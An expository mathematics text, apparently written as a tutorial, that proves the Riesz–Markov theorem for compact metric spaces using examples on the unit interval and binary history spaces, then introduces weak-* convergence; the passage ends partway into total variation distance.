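# Probability measures as functionals on continuous functions: Riesz–Markov duality and weak-* convergence

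## Measures, continuous functions and expectations on a compact space

The Riesz–Markov theorem gives a correspondence between the probability measures on a compact space and certain linear maps on its continuous functions. A probability measure assigns each event a number between 0 and 1, and the corresponding linear map assigns each continuous function its expected value. These expected values determine the probability of every event. Two measures are considered close when they give continuous functions close expected values. The correspondence is the starting point for theories that replace a single probability measure with a set of them, such as imprecise probability and infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning and decision for agents that cannot describe their environment exactly.

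Two useful examples of compact spaces are the unit interval [0,1] and the history space {0,1}^ω, whose points are the infinite sequences h = h₀h₁h₂… of zeros and ones. Each sequence represents a history in which, at each time step t, something either happens (hₜ = 1) or does not (hₜ = 0).

### Metric spaces and compactness

A metric space is a set with a distance d(x, y) ≥ 0 between any two of its points. The definition goes back to Maurice Fréchet's thesis of 1906, whose conditions Willem (2013), in *Epilogue*, a set of historical notes on functional analysis, gives in translation: the distance is zero only when the two points are identical, and the distance from A to B is never more than the distance from A to C plus the distance from C to B. On the unit interval the usual distance is |x − y|. For histories, fix a number γ strictly between 0 and 1 and put

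d(h, h′) = γᵗ, where t is the first time step at which h and h′ differ,

with d(h, h) = 0. If γ = 0.9, two histories that differ at step 0 lie at distance 1, two that first differ at step 3 lie at distance 0.729, and two that first differ at step 50 lie at distance of about 0.005. Only the first difference counts. The history 000000… is exactly as far from 000100000… as it is from 000111111….

The histories that begin with a given finite prefix form a cylinder set. If the prefix consists of the first n symbols of h, the cylinder is the set of all histories within distance γⁿ of h. A sequence of histories therefore converges to h when, for every n, all but finitely many of its members share their first n symbols with h. The choice of γ changes the distances but not which sequences converge.

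A metric space is compact if every sequence in it has a subsequence that converges to a point of the space. The unit interval is compact. The half-open interval (0,1] is not, because the sequence 1, 1/2, 1/3, … and all its subsequences converge to 0, which is not in the interval. The history space is also compact. In any sequence of histories, infinitely many share the same first symbol. Among these, infinitely many share the same second symbol, and so on. Picking one history from each stage, each later in the original sequence than the one before, gives a subsequence that converges to the history formed by the shared symbols. The same argument works for any finite alphabet, but it fails for an infinite one because every history in the sequence could begin with a different symbol.

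### Probability measures

A set is open if, for each of its points, it contains every point within some positive distance of that point. The Borel sets, which serve as the events, are those that can be built from open sets by taking complements and countable unions. A Borel probability measure μ assigns a number μ(E) ≥ 0 to every Borel set E, assigns 1 to the whole space, and is countably additive, which means that the probability of a union of disjoint events E₁, E₂, … is the sum of their probabilities. Émile Borel required countable additivity in 1898 but, as Willem remarks, did not prove that a measure with the properties he wanted exists. Henri Lebesgue proved this in 1901.

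Length is a Borel probability measure on the unit interval. The fair-coin measure on the history space gives probability 2⁻ⁿ to each cylinder whose prefix has n symbols. Any single history has probability 0, since it lies in a cylinder of probability 2⁻ⁿ for every n. The point mass at a point x of X gives probability 1 to every event that contains x and 0 to every other event. ΔX denotes the set of all Borel probability measures on X.

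### Continuous functions

A function f from X to the real numbers is continuous if f(xₙ) converges to f(x) whenever xₙ converges to x. The set of these functions is C(X). The sup norm ‖f‖ is the largest value of |f(x)|, and ‖f − g‖ is the distance between f and g. On the unit interval, the functions x and x² are 1/4 apart, with the largest gap at x = 1/2. Compactness of X guarantees that |f(x)| has a largest value. On (0,1], which is not compact, the function 1/x is continuous but has no largest value.

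On the history space, the function f(h) = h₀, which returns the first symbol, is continuous and has norm 1. Any function that depends only on the first n symbols, for some n, is also continuous. Conversely, every continuous function on the history space can be approximated to within any ε > 0 by a function of this kind. This is because a continuous function on a compact metric space is uniformly continuous, so there is an n such that its values at any two histories with the same first n symbols are within ε of each other.

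### A discounted utility

The standard example of such a function is the discounted utility

u(h) = (1 − γ)(h₀ + γh₁ + γ²h₂ + …),

with the same γ as in the distance. A 1 at step t is worth (1 − γ)γᵗ. These weights add up to 1, so u runs from 0, for the history 000…, to 1, for the history 111….

To see that u is continuous, take two histories that first differ at step t. The terms before step t cancel, and each later term contributes at most its full weight:

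|u(h) − u(h′)| ≤ (1 − γ)(γᵗ + γᵗ⁺¹ + γᵗ⁺² + …) = γᵗ = d(h, h′).

The utilities of two histories thus differ by at most the distance between the histories. The bound is tight, since 000000… and 000111… differ in utility by exactly γ³. Utility is continuous because late steps carry little weight. With γ = 0.9, the first 44 symbols determine u(h) to within 0.01.

When a fair coin decides every step, the expected value of u is 1/2, because each hₜ has expected value 1/2 and the weights add up to 1. This argument exchanges an expectation with an infinite sum, which needs justification. Let uₙ be the sum of the first n terms. This sum is finite, so its expected value is (1 − γⁿ)/2 by linearity. The remaining terms add up to between 0 and γⁿ on every history, so the expected value of u lies between (1 − γⁿ)/2 and (1 + γⁿ)/2. For γ = 0.9, these bounds are about 0.326 and 0.674 after ten steps, and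 0.495 and 0.505 after 44. Both bounds converge to 1/2 as n grows.

The bound on the leftover terms does not depend on the coin, so the cut-off works for any probability measure on histories. *Proof section to an introduction to reinforcement learning*, a companion to a tutorial on the background of infra-Bayesianism, takes the same limit using the dominated convergence theorem, a general result on exchanging limits and integrals. Bounding the leftover terms directly is more elementary and gives an error bound.

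For γ = 1/2, the utility u(h) is the number between 0 and 1 whose binary digits are h₀, h₁, h₂ and so on. If fair coin flips determine the digits, the number falls in any subinterval of [0,1] with probability equal to that subinterval's length. The two example spaces are closely related in this sense.

### Linear functionals

A functional on C(X) is a map L that assigns a real number L(f) to each continuous function f. It is linear if L(af + bg) = aL(f) + bL(g) for all functions f, g and numbers a, b. It is positive if L(f) ≥ 0 whenever f ≥ 0 everywhere, and normalised if L(1) = 1, where 1 is the constant function. Expectation under a probability measure μ, written μ(f) = ∫ f dμ, is linear, positive and normalised. On the unit interval, the average of f and the single value f(1/2) are both examples. On the history space, f(000…) is the expectation of f under the point mass at the all-zero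 history. The map from f to f(1) − f(0) on the unit interval is linear but not positive, because it sends the non-negative function 1 − x to −1.

A positive, normalised linear functional L on the continuous functions is automatically continuous. Every function f lies between the constants −‖f‖ and ‖f‖. Since L preserves order and is normalised, L(f) lies between the same two numbers, so |L(f)| ≤ ‖f‖. Applying this bound to a difference f − g shows that if two functions are within ε of each other, their values under L are too.

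The dual space of C(X) is the set of linear functionals L on C(X) for which there is a constant M with |L(f)| ≤ M‖f‖ for every f. It contains the expectations, with M = 1, and differences such as f(1) − f(0) on the interval or f(111…) − f(000…) on the history space, with M = 2. On a compact metric space, every member of the dual is integration against a signed measure, which is a difference of two finite non-negative measures (Delatte, 2023, *Lecture 13. Riesz-Markov-Kakutani representation theorem*).

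### Two descriptions of a belief

A belief about which point of X is the true one can be described by the probability of each event or by the expected value of each continuous function. We compute the expected value of a continuous function f from the probabilities by integration. We divide the range of f into thin bands, multiply a value from each band by the probability that f falls in that band, add the products, and take the limit as the widths of the bands shrink to zero.

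A single expected value does not determine a belief. Suppose that one toss of a fair coin settles the entire history, which is then either 000… or 111…. The expected utility is 1/2, the same as when an independent toss decides each step. But the two beliefs give different expected values for u², which is also a continuous function. Under the single toss, the expected value of u² is 1/2. Under independent tosses, it is 1/4 plus the variance of u, which is (1 − γ)/(4(1 + γ)), so for γ = 0.9 the total is about 0.263. This leaves the question of whether the expected values of all continuous functions together determine every probability.

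*The Riesz-Markov-Kakutani theorem*, a set of lecture slides from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, presents the task as finding the measure from the integral. The indicator function 1_E equals 1 on the event E and 0 elsewhere, so its expected value is the probability of E. However, we cannot simply define μ(E) = L(1_E) for every event, because L is defined only for continuous functions and most indicators are discontinuous. On the unit interval, this definition works only for the empty event and the whole interval, because a continuous function there cannot go from 0 to 1 without passing through the values in between.

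The history space is easier to work with. The indicator of a cylinder depends on finitely many symbols, so it is continuous, and L gives the cylinder's probability directly. But the indicator of the event that a 1 occurs at some time is discontinuous, because the histories 1000…, 0100…, 0010… all belong to the event and converge to 000…, which does not. L is therefore not defined on this indicator.

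By the Riesz–Markov theorem, if X is a compact metric space and L is a positive, normalised linear functional on C(X), there is exactly one Borel probability measure μ with L(f) = μ(f) for every f in C(X). The proof recovers the probabilities of events with discontinuous indicators by approximating those indicators with continuous functions. On compact spaces that are not metrizable, uniqueness requires μ to be regular, meaning that one can approximate the measure of each event by open sets from outside and by compact sets from inside. Every Borel probability measure on a compact metric space is regular, so the condition need not be stated there.

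### History of the theorem

Frigyes Riesz came to the theorem from a question about ordinary integrals. In 1907 he and Fréchet independently showed that every continuous linear operation on square-integrable functions is integration against a fixed function. Riesz (1949), in *L'évolution de la notion d'intégrale depuis Lebesgue*, recalled that this led him to ask whether every continuous linear operation A on the continuous functions of an interval has the form A(f) = ∫ f(x)a(x) dx. The simple operation f ↦ f(x₀) does not, because a would have to vanish almost everywhere, making the integral zero for every f.

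In 1909 Riesz found that an integral due to Thomas Stieltjes removes the difficulty. It replaces the lengths xᵢ − xᵢ₋₁ in the approximating sums with the increments α(xᵢ) − α(xᵢ₋₁) of some function α. For a probability measure on [0,1], α(x) can be the probability of the interval from 0 to x, so a point mass at x₀ gives a jump from 0 to 1 at x₀. Riesz acknowledged that Jacques Hadamard and Fréchet had found an affirmative answer before him. Hadamard's 1903 version expresses A(f) as a limit of ordinary integrals, which requires a family of functions instead of the single function α.

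Accounts differ slightly on who extended the theorem to compact metric spaces. Majer and Mantegazza (2025), in *A quick proof of the Riesz–Markov–Kakutani representation theorem*, credit Stefan Banach in 1937, while Jakubowski (2026), in *The Riesz representation in submetric spaces and its probabilistic aspects*, credits Stanisław Saks, who built on Banach's work. Andrey Markov Jr., the son of the Markov of Markov chains, treated normal spaces, in which any two disjoint closed sets have disjoint open neighbourhoods, in *On mean values and exterior densities* (published under the spelling Markoff, 1938). Many such spaces are not compact, and at this generality his set functions are only finitely additive. Shizuo Kakutani proved the theorem in 1941 for all compact Hausdorff spaces, where Hausdorff means that any two distinct points have disjoint neighbourhoods. Majer and Mantegazza regard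 the metric case as essentially no harder than the interval case. Without a metric, there can be Borel sets outside the family generated by the continuous functions, and extending the measure to them takes a separate topological argument.

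## Recovering a probability measure from its expectations

Let L be a positive, normalised linear functional on the continuous functions of a compact metric space X. By the Riesz–Markov theorem, a probability measure μ whose expectation is L exists and is unique. To prove existence, we must construct the probability of every event from the values of L. The proof of uniqueness is shorter, and its method is also the practical way to find the probability of a particular event.

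The condition L(1) = 1 only sets the scale. If L(1) is some other positive number c, the theorem applies to L/c, and multiplying the resulting probability measure by c gives a finite measure of total mass c that represents L. If L(1) = 0, then L is zero on every function. This follows from the earlier bound for normalised functionals, which del Rio, Franco and Lara (2016) state in *A short proof of F. Riesz representation Theorem* for any positive linear functional:

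|L(f)| ≤ L(1)·‖f‖.

Conversely, a linear functional with L(1) = 1 and |L(f)| ≤ ‖f‖ for every f is positive. It is enough to check functions with 0 ≤ f ≤ 1, since any other non-negative function is a positive multiple of one of these. Then 1 − f also lies between 0 and 1, so 1 − L(f) = L(1 − f) ≤ 1, and hence L(f) ≥ 0.

### The history space

The theorem is easiest to prove on the history space, where many events have continuous indicators. Consider the events that depend on only finitely many symbols, such as the event that exactly two of the first five symbols are 1. Each of them is a finite union of cylinders (ten cylinders in this case). Complements, finite unions and finite intersections of such events are again of this kind. Their indicators are continuous, so we can define

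μ(A) = L(1_A).

Since 0 ≤ 1_A ≤ 1, this number lies between 0 and 1. If A and B are disjoint, then 1_{A∪B} = 1_A + 1_B, so μ(A ∪ B) = μ(A) + μ(B) by linearity. In particular, the probability of a prefix w is the sum of the probabilities of its two continuations w0 and w1. Conversely, any non-negative numbers that satisfy this rule, with 1 for the empty prefix, define a positive functional. Its value on a function f of the first n symbols is the sum of f(w)μ(w) over all prefixes w of length n, and it extends to the other continuous functions by approximation. A belief about histories is therefore equivalent to an assignment of probabilities to all finite prefixes that satisfies this rule.

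A measure must also be countably additive. Suppose A is the union of disjoint events A₁, A₂, …, where A and each Aₙ depend on finitely many symbols. Then only finitely many of the Aₙ are non-empty, so finite additivity gives μ(A) = μ(A₁) + μ(A₂) + ….

To see this, let Rₙ be the part of A outside A₁, …, Aₙ, and suppose no Rₙ is empty. Pick a history hₙ in each Rₙ. By compactness, some subsequence converges to a history h. Fix m. Membership in R_m depends only on the first k symbols, for some k. Far enough along the subsequence, hₙ has the same first k symbols as h, and it lies in R_m because Rₙ is contained in R_m once n ≥ m. So h lies in R_m. Since this holds for every m, h belongs to A but to none of the Aₙ, a contradiction.

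The argument fails for an infinite alphabet because the events "the first symbol is k", for k = 0, 1, 2, …, split the space into infinitely many non-empty pieces, and finite additivity does not determine the sum of their probabilities.

Constantin Carathéodory's extension theorem takes μ from these events to all Borel sets. For an arbitrary set E of histories, let μ*(E) be the greatest lower bound of the sums μ(A₁) + μ(A₂) + … over all sequences of finitely determined events that together cover E. This function is an outer measure: it gives 0 to the empty set, it never decreases when a set grows, and its value on a countable union is at most the sum of its values on the parts. It need not be additive on all sets. Carathéodory keeps only the sets E that split every set S additively,

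μ*(S) = μ*(S ∩ E) + μ*(S ∖ E),

and calls them measurable. Delatte proves that complements and countable unions of measurable sets are measurable, and that μ* is countably additive on them. The additivity follows from two inequalities. For disjoint measurable sets E₁, E₂, …, the splitting rule gives μ*(E₁ ∪ … ∪ Eₙ) = μ*(E₁) + … + μ*(Eₙ) for every n, so the whole union has at least the value of the infinite sum. It has at most that value because μ* is an outer measure.

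Because μ is countably additive on the finitely determined events, those events are measurable and keep their original probabilities. Every open set of histories is a countable union of cylinders, so all Borel sets are measurable too.

We now check that the expectation under μ is L. The two agree on any function g of finitely many symbols, since g is a finite linear combination of cylinder indicators. For a general continuous f and any ε > 0, choose such a g with ‖f − g‖ ≤ ε. Then L(f) and μ(f) both lie within ε of L(g), so they differ by at most 2ε. Since ε is arbitrary, they are equal. No other measure represents L, because every representing measure gives each cylinder A the probability L(1_A), and a probability measure on histories is determined by its values on cylinders.

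The measure also assigns probabilities to events that L cannot evaluate directly, such as the event that a 1 occurs at some time. The complement of this event contains only the history 000…, which is the intersection of the cylinders with prefixes 0, 00, 000 and so on. By countable additivity, the probability of 000… is the limit of the probabilities of these cylinders. If an independent fair toss determines each step, the cylinder probabilities are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, …, so a 1 occurs with probability 1. If one fair toss determines the whole history, each of these cylinders has probability 1/2, and so does the event that a 1 occurs.

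### From histories to other compact spaces

In *The Riesz representation theorem*, Sunder (2008) deduces the theorem for every compact metric space from the case of histories. The proof uses the fact that every non-empty compact metric space X is the image of the history space under some continuous map p, a result often attributed to Felix Hausdorff and Pavel Alexandroff (*Functional Analysis*, 2021). To construct p, we cover X by finitely many closed sets of diameter at most 1, cover each of these by finitely many closed subsets of diameter at most 1/2, and continue with diameters shrinking to 0. A history h encodes a choice of one set at each stage, each inside the one before, and p(h) is the single point common to all the chosen sets. For the unit interval, p(h) can be the number with binary digits h₀, h₁, h₂, …, which is the discounted utility with γ = 1/2.

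If f is a continuous function on X, then h ↦ f(p(h)) is a continuous function on histories with the same norm. We assign it the value L(f). The Hahn–Banach theorem extends this assignment to a linear functional L̃ on all continuous functions of histories, with |L̃(g)| ≤ ‖g‖. Since L̃(1) = 1, the converse proved above shows that L̃ is positive, so it is the expectation under some measure ν on histories. The measure we want gives each event E in X the ν-probability that p(h) falls in E.

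This ν is often not unique. Suppose L(f) = f(1/2) on the unit interval. The histories 1000… and 0111… are both binary expansions of 1/2, so ν can be the point mass at either of them or any mixture of the two. Every choice produces the same μ, the point mass at 1/2.

The Hahn–Banach theorem guarantees that L̃ exists but gives no formula for it. A direct construction on X gives a formula for μ and makes the role of compactness clearer.

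### Dini's theorem and Daniell's condition

If continuous functions f₁ ≥ f₂ ≥ … ≥ 0 on a compact metric space converge to 0 at every point, then they converge uniformly, meaning that their maximum values ‖fₙ‖ converge to 0. This is Dini's theorem, named after Ulisse Dini.

The proof resembles the argument about histories. If the theorem were false, there would be an ε > 0 with ‖fₙ‖ ≥ ε for every n, so for each n there would be a point xₙ with fₙ(xₙ) ≥ ε. Some subsequence of these points converges to a point x. For each m, every n ≥ m satisfies f_m(xₙ) ≥ fₙ(xₙ) ≥ ε, so f_m(x) ≥ ε by continuity. This contradicts the convergence of f_m(x) to 0.

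For example, the functions xⁿ(1 − x) on [0,1] decrease to 0 at every point as n grows. The peak, at x = n/(n + 1), moves towards 1, and its height falls from about 0.035 for n = 10 to about 0.0037 for n = 100. The expected value of x¹⁰⁰(1 − x) is therefore at most 0.0037 under every probability measure on the interval.

The theorem needs each of its assumptions:

- The limit must be continuous. The functions xⁿ on [0,1] decrease to a limit that is 1 at x = 1 and 0 elsewhere, and all of them have norm 1.
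- The space must be compact. On (0,1], the functions max(0, 1 − nx) decrease to 0 at every point, but each of them takes values arbitrarily close to 1.
- The sequence must be monotone. On [0,1], a triangular bump of height 1 over the interval from 0 to 2/n converges to 0 at every point without getting any lower.

Now apply a positive functional L with L(1) = 1 to a decreasing sequence of this kind. Since 0 ≤ L(fₙ) ≤ ‖fₙ‖, Dini's theorem gives

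L(fₙ) → 0 whenever continuous functions fₙ decrease to 0 at every point.

This property is called Daniell's condition, after Percy Daniell. *Continuous integration logic* (2019) proves the Riesz–Markov theorem on a compact metric space by using Dini's theorem to verify the condition and Daniell's theory of integration to obtain the measure.

For events with continuous indicators, the condition amounts to countable additivity. In the argument about histories, the indicators of the remainders Rₙ decrease to 0 at every point, and μ(A) equals the infinite sum exactly when L(1_{Rₙ}) converges to 0. Dini's theorem gives the stronger conclusion that Rₙ is eventually empty, because the indicators converge uniformly to 0 and an indicator that is below 1 everywhere must be zero everywhere.

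Daniell's theorem, from 1918, needs no topology. *An Introduction to T-Systems* (di Dio, 2024) gives a full proof. The theorem applies to a class of functions on an arbitrary set, provided the class is closed under a few operations such as sums and minima. A positive linear functional on such a class is integration against a measure if it satisfies Daniell's condition. The condition is also necessary, since the integrals of functions that decrease to 0 converge to 0. Di Dio points out that the representation theorem for general locally compact spaces follows from Daniell's theorem and a 1925 lemma of Pavel Urysohn, both of which predate Kakutani's proof. The lemma ensures that there are enough continuous functions.

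For a linear functional, convergence along sequences that decrease to 0 implies convergence along sequences that decrease or increase to any continuous limit f, since we can apply the condition to fₙ − f or f − fₙ. Cheridito, Kupper and Tangpi (2015), in *Representation of increasing convex functionals with countably additive measures*, show that these properties are not equivalent for convex functionals, and a change of sign gives the same result for concave ones. They also construct a positive linear functional on the bounded sequences that violates Daniell's condition and so does not come from a measure.

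### Constructing the measure

Suppose for a moment that we already had the measure μ, and let U be an open set other than the whole space. The functions

fₙ(x) = min(1, n·d(x, X∖U)),

where d(x, X∖U) is the distance from x to the nearest point outside U, are continuous and vanish outside U. At every point of U they increase to 1, because each such point lies at a positive distance from the complement. So L(fₙ) would have to converge to μ(U). With this motivation, *Another Riesz Representation Theorem* (2018), a set of notes from the University of British Columbia, defines

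μ*(U) = the least upper bound of L(f) over continuous f with 0 ≤ f ≤ 1 and f = 0 outside U

for open U, and for an arbitrary set E

μ*(E) = the greatest lower bound of μ*(U) over open sets U that contain E.

The two definitions agree if E is open, because a larger open set allows more functions f. The proof that μ* yields the required measure has four steps.

The first is to show that μ* is an outer measure. Only the inequality for countable unions takes work. Let U be the union of open sets U₁, U₂, …, and let f be a continuous function with 0 ≤ f ≤ 1 that vanishes outside U. Write gᵢ(x) for the distance from x to the complement of Uᵢ (or put gᵢ = 1 if Uᵢ is the whole space), and let

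sₙ = min(f, n(g₁ + … + gₙ)).

At any point of U, some gᵢ is positive, so sₙ equals f there once n is large enough. Outside U both functions are 0. The differences f − sₙ are therefore continuous and decrease to 0 at every point, and L(sₙ) converges to L(f) by Daniell's condition. On the other hand, sₙ is at most the sum of the n functions min(f, ngᵢ) with i ≤ n. The function min(f, ngᵢ) lies between 0 and 1 and vanishes outside Uᵢ, so

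L(sₙ) ≤ μ*(U₁) + … + μ*(Uₙ).

If we let n grow and then take the least upper bound over f, we get μ*(U) ≤ μ*(U₁) + μ*(U₂) + …. For arbitrary sets E₁, E₂, …, we choose an open set Uᵢ containing each Eᵢ with μ*(Uᵢ) ≤ μ*(Eᵢ) + ε/2ⁱ. The extra terms sum to at most ε, and ε is arbitrary, so the same inequality holds for the sets Eᵢ and their union.

Delatte and *Statistical mechanics of mean-field disordered systems* (2023) instead use a partition of unity, writing the constant 1 on a compact set as a finite sum of functions that each vanish outside one of the Uᵢ. Both use compactness to reduce the infinite cover to a finite one.

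The second step is to show that open sets are measurable in Carathéodory's sense. Let U be open and S arbitrary. We need μ*(S) ≥ μ*(S ∩ U) + μ*(S ∖ U), since the opposite inequality holds for every outer measure. Assume first that S is an open set V. Choose a continuous function f with 0 ≤ f ≤ 1 that vanishes outside V ∩ U and satisfies L(f) > μ*(V ∩ U) − ε. Trim it to f′ = max(f − ε, 0). This lowers the value of L by at most ε, and f′ vanishes outside the closed set K on which f ≥ ε. Since K lies inside U, the open set V∖K contains V∖U. Choose a second function g with 0 ≤ g ≤ 1 that vanishes outside V∖K and satisfies L(g) > μ*(V∖K) − ε. At no point are f′ and g both positive, so f′ + g lies between 0 and 1, and it vanishes outside V. Hence

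μ*(V) ≥ L(f′) + L(g) > μ*(V ∩ U) + μ*(V ∖ U) − 3ε.

For a general S, apply this to an open set V that contains S and has μ*(V) ≤ μ*(S) + ε.

Without the trimming, the sum of the two functions could exceed 1 near the boundary of U. The notes from British Columbia avoid this differently, by choosing g to vanish wherever f exceeds a small number δ and dividing both functions by 1 + δ.

The third step is to apply Carathéodory's theorem, which shows that μ* is countably additive on the measurable sets. These include the open sets and therefore all Borel sets. The restriction of μ* to the Borel sets is the measure μ, and its total mass is μ(X) = L(1) = 1.

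The last step is to check that μ(f) = L(f). Since L and μ are linear and agree on constants, we may shift and rescale f so that 0 ≤ f ≤ 1. Cut f into n horizontal slices of thickness 1/n,

fᵢ = min(f, i/n) − min(f, (i − 1)/n) for i = 1, …, n,

which add up to f. Let Uᵢ be the open set on which f > i/n. The function nfᵢ lies between 0 and 1, equals 1 on Uᵢ, and vanishes outside Uᵢ₋₁. By the definition of μ on open sets,

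μ(Uᵢ) ≤ L(nfᵢ) ≤ μ(Uᵢ₋₁).

The right-hand inequality holds because nfᵢ is one of the functions that compete for the least upper bound on Uᵢ₋₁. The left-hand one holds because every function that competes on Uᵢ is at most nfᵢ. The integral of nfᵢ under μ obeys the same two inequalities. Adding up the slices, we find that L(f) and μ(f) both lie between

(μ(U₁) + … + μ(Uₙ))/n and (μ(U₀) + … + μ(Uₙ₋₁))/n.

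These bounds differ by at most 1/n, and n is arbitrary, so L(f) = μ(f). Delatte slices f in the same way but uses the closed sets where f ≥ i/n, which requires an additional lemma about compact sets.

The construction uses compactness only to prove Daniell's condition in the first step and to ensure that continuous functions on X are bounded. On any other metric space, the same proof works for a positive functional on the bounded continuous functions, provided the functional satisfies Daniell's condition. *Measures and all that* (2014) also treats bounded continuous functions on a metric space first and then specialises to compact spaces.

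Majer and Mantegazza found a shorter proof that first constructs a measure on the product of X with the real line. For continuous functions u ≤ v, they assign the volume L(v − u) to the region of pairs (x, t) with u(x) ≤ t < v(x). If countably many disjoint regions of this kind fill another one, their heights above each point x add up to its height there. The partial sums of the heights are continuous functions that increase to a continuous limit, so Dini's theorem makes the convergence uniform, and the volumes add up too. Carathéodory's theorem then extends the volume to a measure on the product, and μ(E) is the volume of E × [0,1). The expected value of a non-negative function is the volume under its graph.

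### Uniqueness

Suppose that a Borel probability measure ν also satisfies ν(f) = L(f) for every continuous f. Let C be a non-empty closed set, and for k = 1, 2, 3, … define the ramp function

r_k(x) = max(0, 1 − k·d(x, C)),

which equals 1 on C and falls to 0 at distance 1/k from it. The ramps are continuous. As k grows they decrease to 1 on C and to 0 elsewhere, because a point outside a closed set lies at a positive distance from it. By the dominated convergence theorem, μ(r_k) converges to μ(C) and ν(r_k) converges to ν(C). Both sequences consist of the same numbers L(r_k), so μ(C) = ν(C).

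Two probability measures that agree on closed sets agree on all events. Sunder derives this from regularity, the fact that every event E lies between a closed set C and an open set U with μ(U∖C) as small as we like. If E is closed, we can take C = E and let U be the set of points within distance 1/n of E, for a large n. If an event has such an approximation, so does its complement, because taking complements swaps open and closed sets. For a countable union, we approximate the nth event to within ε/2ⁿ, then take the union of all the open sets and the union of sufficiently many of the closed ones. So every Borel set has this property, and its probability is the least upper bound of the probabilities of the closed sets inside it.

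The ramps also bound the error at each stage:

μ(C) ≤ L(r_k) ≤ the probability of lying within distance 1/k of C.

Every value L(r_k) is thus an upper bound on μ(C), the probability of C, and μ(C) is the greatest lower bound of L(f) over the continuous functions f ≥ 0 with f ≥ 1 on C. The *Riesz–Markov–Kakutani representation theorem* in Mathlib, a library for the proof assistant Lean, starts from this formula for compact sets instead of the formula for open sets. Mathlib's *Riesz–Markov–Kakutani representation theorem for real-linear functionals* contains a complete computer-checked proof for locally compact Hausdorff spaces, including uniqueness. Lin (2025) announced the formalisation of uniqueness that August in *Uniqueness in Riesz–Markov–Kakutani representation theorem*. Hirata (2024), in *The Riesz Representation Theorem*, formalised the theorem in another proof assistant, Isabelle.

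### Finding a point mass

Consider the functional

L(f) = ½f(0) + ½∫₀¹ f(x) dx

on the continuous functions on the unit interval. It is linear and positive, and L(1) = 1. To find the probability of the single point 0, apply L to the ramps max(0, 1 − x/ε). Such a ramp equals 1 at x = 0, and the area under it is ε/2, so L gives it the value ½ + ε/4. That is 0.525 for ε = 0.1 and 0.5025 for ε = 0.01. The limit is ½, so μ has a point mass of ½ at 0.

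For any point c strictly inside the interval, a ramp that falls to 0 on both sides of c has area ε once ε is small enough. Its value under L is ε/2, which converges to 0, so c has probability 0. For the closed interval from 0 to 1/2, a ramp that falls to 0 between 1/2 and 1/2 + ε has the value 0.75 + ε/4, so the probability is the limit, 0.75. The open set (0,1] must be approximated from below, using the functions min(1, x/ε), which vanish at 0. Their values are ½ − ε/4, or 0.475 and 0.4975 for the two choices of ε, and the limit is again ½.

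We can recover expected values from these probabilities by slicing. For f(x) = x and n = 10, the set Uᵢ where f > i/10 has probability ½(1 − i/10), and the last step of the construction gives bounds of 0.225 and 0.275 on L(f). The true value is L(f) = ½·0 + ½·½ = 0.25.

No single ramp can establish that there is a point mass at 0. Suppose we spread the mass at 0 evenly over the interval from 0 to 0.0001. The ramp's expected value changes only from 0.525 to 0.52475 for ε = 0.1, and from 0.5025 to 0.5 for ε = 0.01. The difference is plain when ε is much smaller than 0.0001. At ε = 0.000001, the expected value is about 0.0025 for the spread-out mass and just above 0.5 for the point mass. The probability of {0} depends on the limit as ε → 0, and two measures can give nearly the same expected values for many continuous functions even though their probabilities for {0} differ by ½.

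A point mass at the left end of the interval also needs care in Riesz's original version of the theorem, where L(f) is a Stieltjes integral with respect to an increasing function α. To include this mass, Del Rio and colleagues set α(0) = 0 and require continuity from the right only at points strictly between the two ends. In this example, α(x) = (1 + x)/2 for x > 0, so the jump at 0 contributes ½f(0) and the rest of α contributes half the ordinary integral. If α(x) were instead the probability of the closed interval from 0 to x for every x, then α(0) would be ½, the increments of α over the unit interval would add up to only ½, and the integral would omit the term ½f(0).

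### Signed measures

To find the signed measure that represents a functional L in the dual space of C(X), we split L into two positive parts. For f ≥ 0, define L⁺(f) as the least upper bound of L(g) over continuous g with 0 ≤ g ≤ f. Delatte shows that L⁺ extends to a positive linear functional and that L⁻ = L⁺ − L is also positive. L⁺ and L⁻ are integration against finite measures μ⁺ and μ⁻, so L is integration against the signed measure μ⁺ − μ⁻. The norm of L, which is the least M with |L(f)| ≤ M‖f‖ for every f, equals the total variation μ⁺(X) + μ⁻(X). For example, the functional f(0) − ∫₀¹ f(x) dx has norm 2. No continuous function with norm 1 reaches this value, but the functions 2·max(0, 1 − x/ε) − 1 come within ε of it. When L is the difference between the expectations under two probability measures, its norm is twice the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the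 same event.

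## Choosing what it means for two beliefs to be close

Spreading a point mass at 0 evenly over a short enough interval around 0 hardly changes the expected value of a given continuous function, but it reduces the probability of {0} from 1 to 0. Whether the two measures are close therefore depends on which quantities we compare, and whether we compare them one at a time or all at once.

### The weak-* topology

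A sequence of measures μₙ in ΔX converges to μ in the weak-* sense if μₙ(f) converges to μ(f) for every continuous function f. To say when two individual measures are close, we choose finitely many continuous test functions f₁, …, f_k and a tolerance ε > 0. The corresponding basic neighbourhood of μ is

N(μ; f₁, …, f_k; ε) = the set of ν in ΔX with |ν(fᵢ) − μ(fᵢ)| < ε for i = 1, …, k.

A set of measures is open in the weak-* topology if it contains a basic neighbourhood of each of its members. Equivalently, the weak-* topology is the smallest topology that makes the map μ ↦ μ(f) continuous for every f (Lyons 2026, *Weak and Weak\* Topologies*).

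For example, let μ be length on the unit interval, with test functions x and x² and tolerance 0.01. The measure that gives probability 1/10 to each of the points 0.05, 0.15, …, 0.95 lies in this neighbourhood, because x and x² have expected values 0.5 and 0.3325 under it, compared with 0.5 and 0.3333 under μ. Yet it gives probability 1 to a set of ten points, to which μ gives probability 0.

If μₙ converges to μ, every basic neighbourhood of μ contains all but finitely many of the μₙ. Each of the k test functions has a threshold beyond which its expected value under μₙ stays within ε of its expected value under μ, so past the largest threshold all k conditions hold. Infinitely many test functions might have no largest threshold, which is why the definition allows only finitely many.

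On the history space, we can use the indicators of the 2ⁿ cylinders with prefixes of length n as test functions. The measures ν that give every prefix of length n nearly the same probability as μ then form a neighbourhood of μ. Every weak-* neighbourhood of μ contains one of this kind, because functions of finitely many symbols approximate all continuous functions. Two beliefs about histories are therefore close if they nearly agree about the first n symbols for a large enough n.

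The Encyclopedia of Mathematics article *Convergence of measures* notes that on bounded sets of measures the weak-* topology comes from a metric. ΔX is such a set, so we can work with convergent sequences instead of neighbourhoods.

### Total variation distance and setwise convergence

The total variation distance between μ and ν is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event:

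d(μ, ν) = the maximum of |μ(E) − ν(E)| over all events E.

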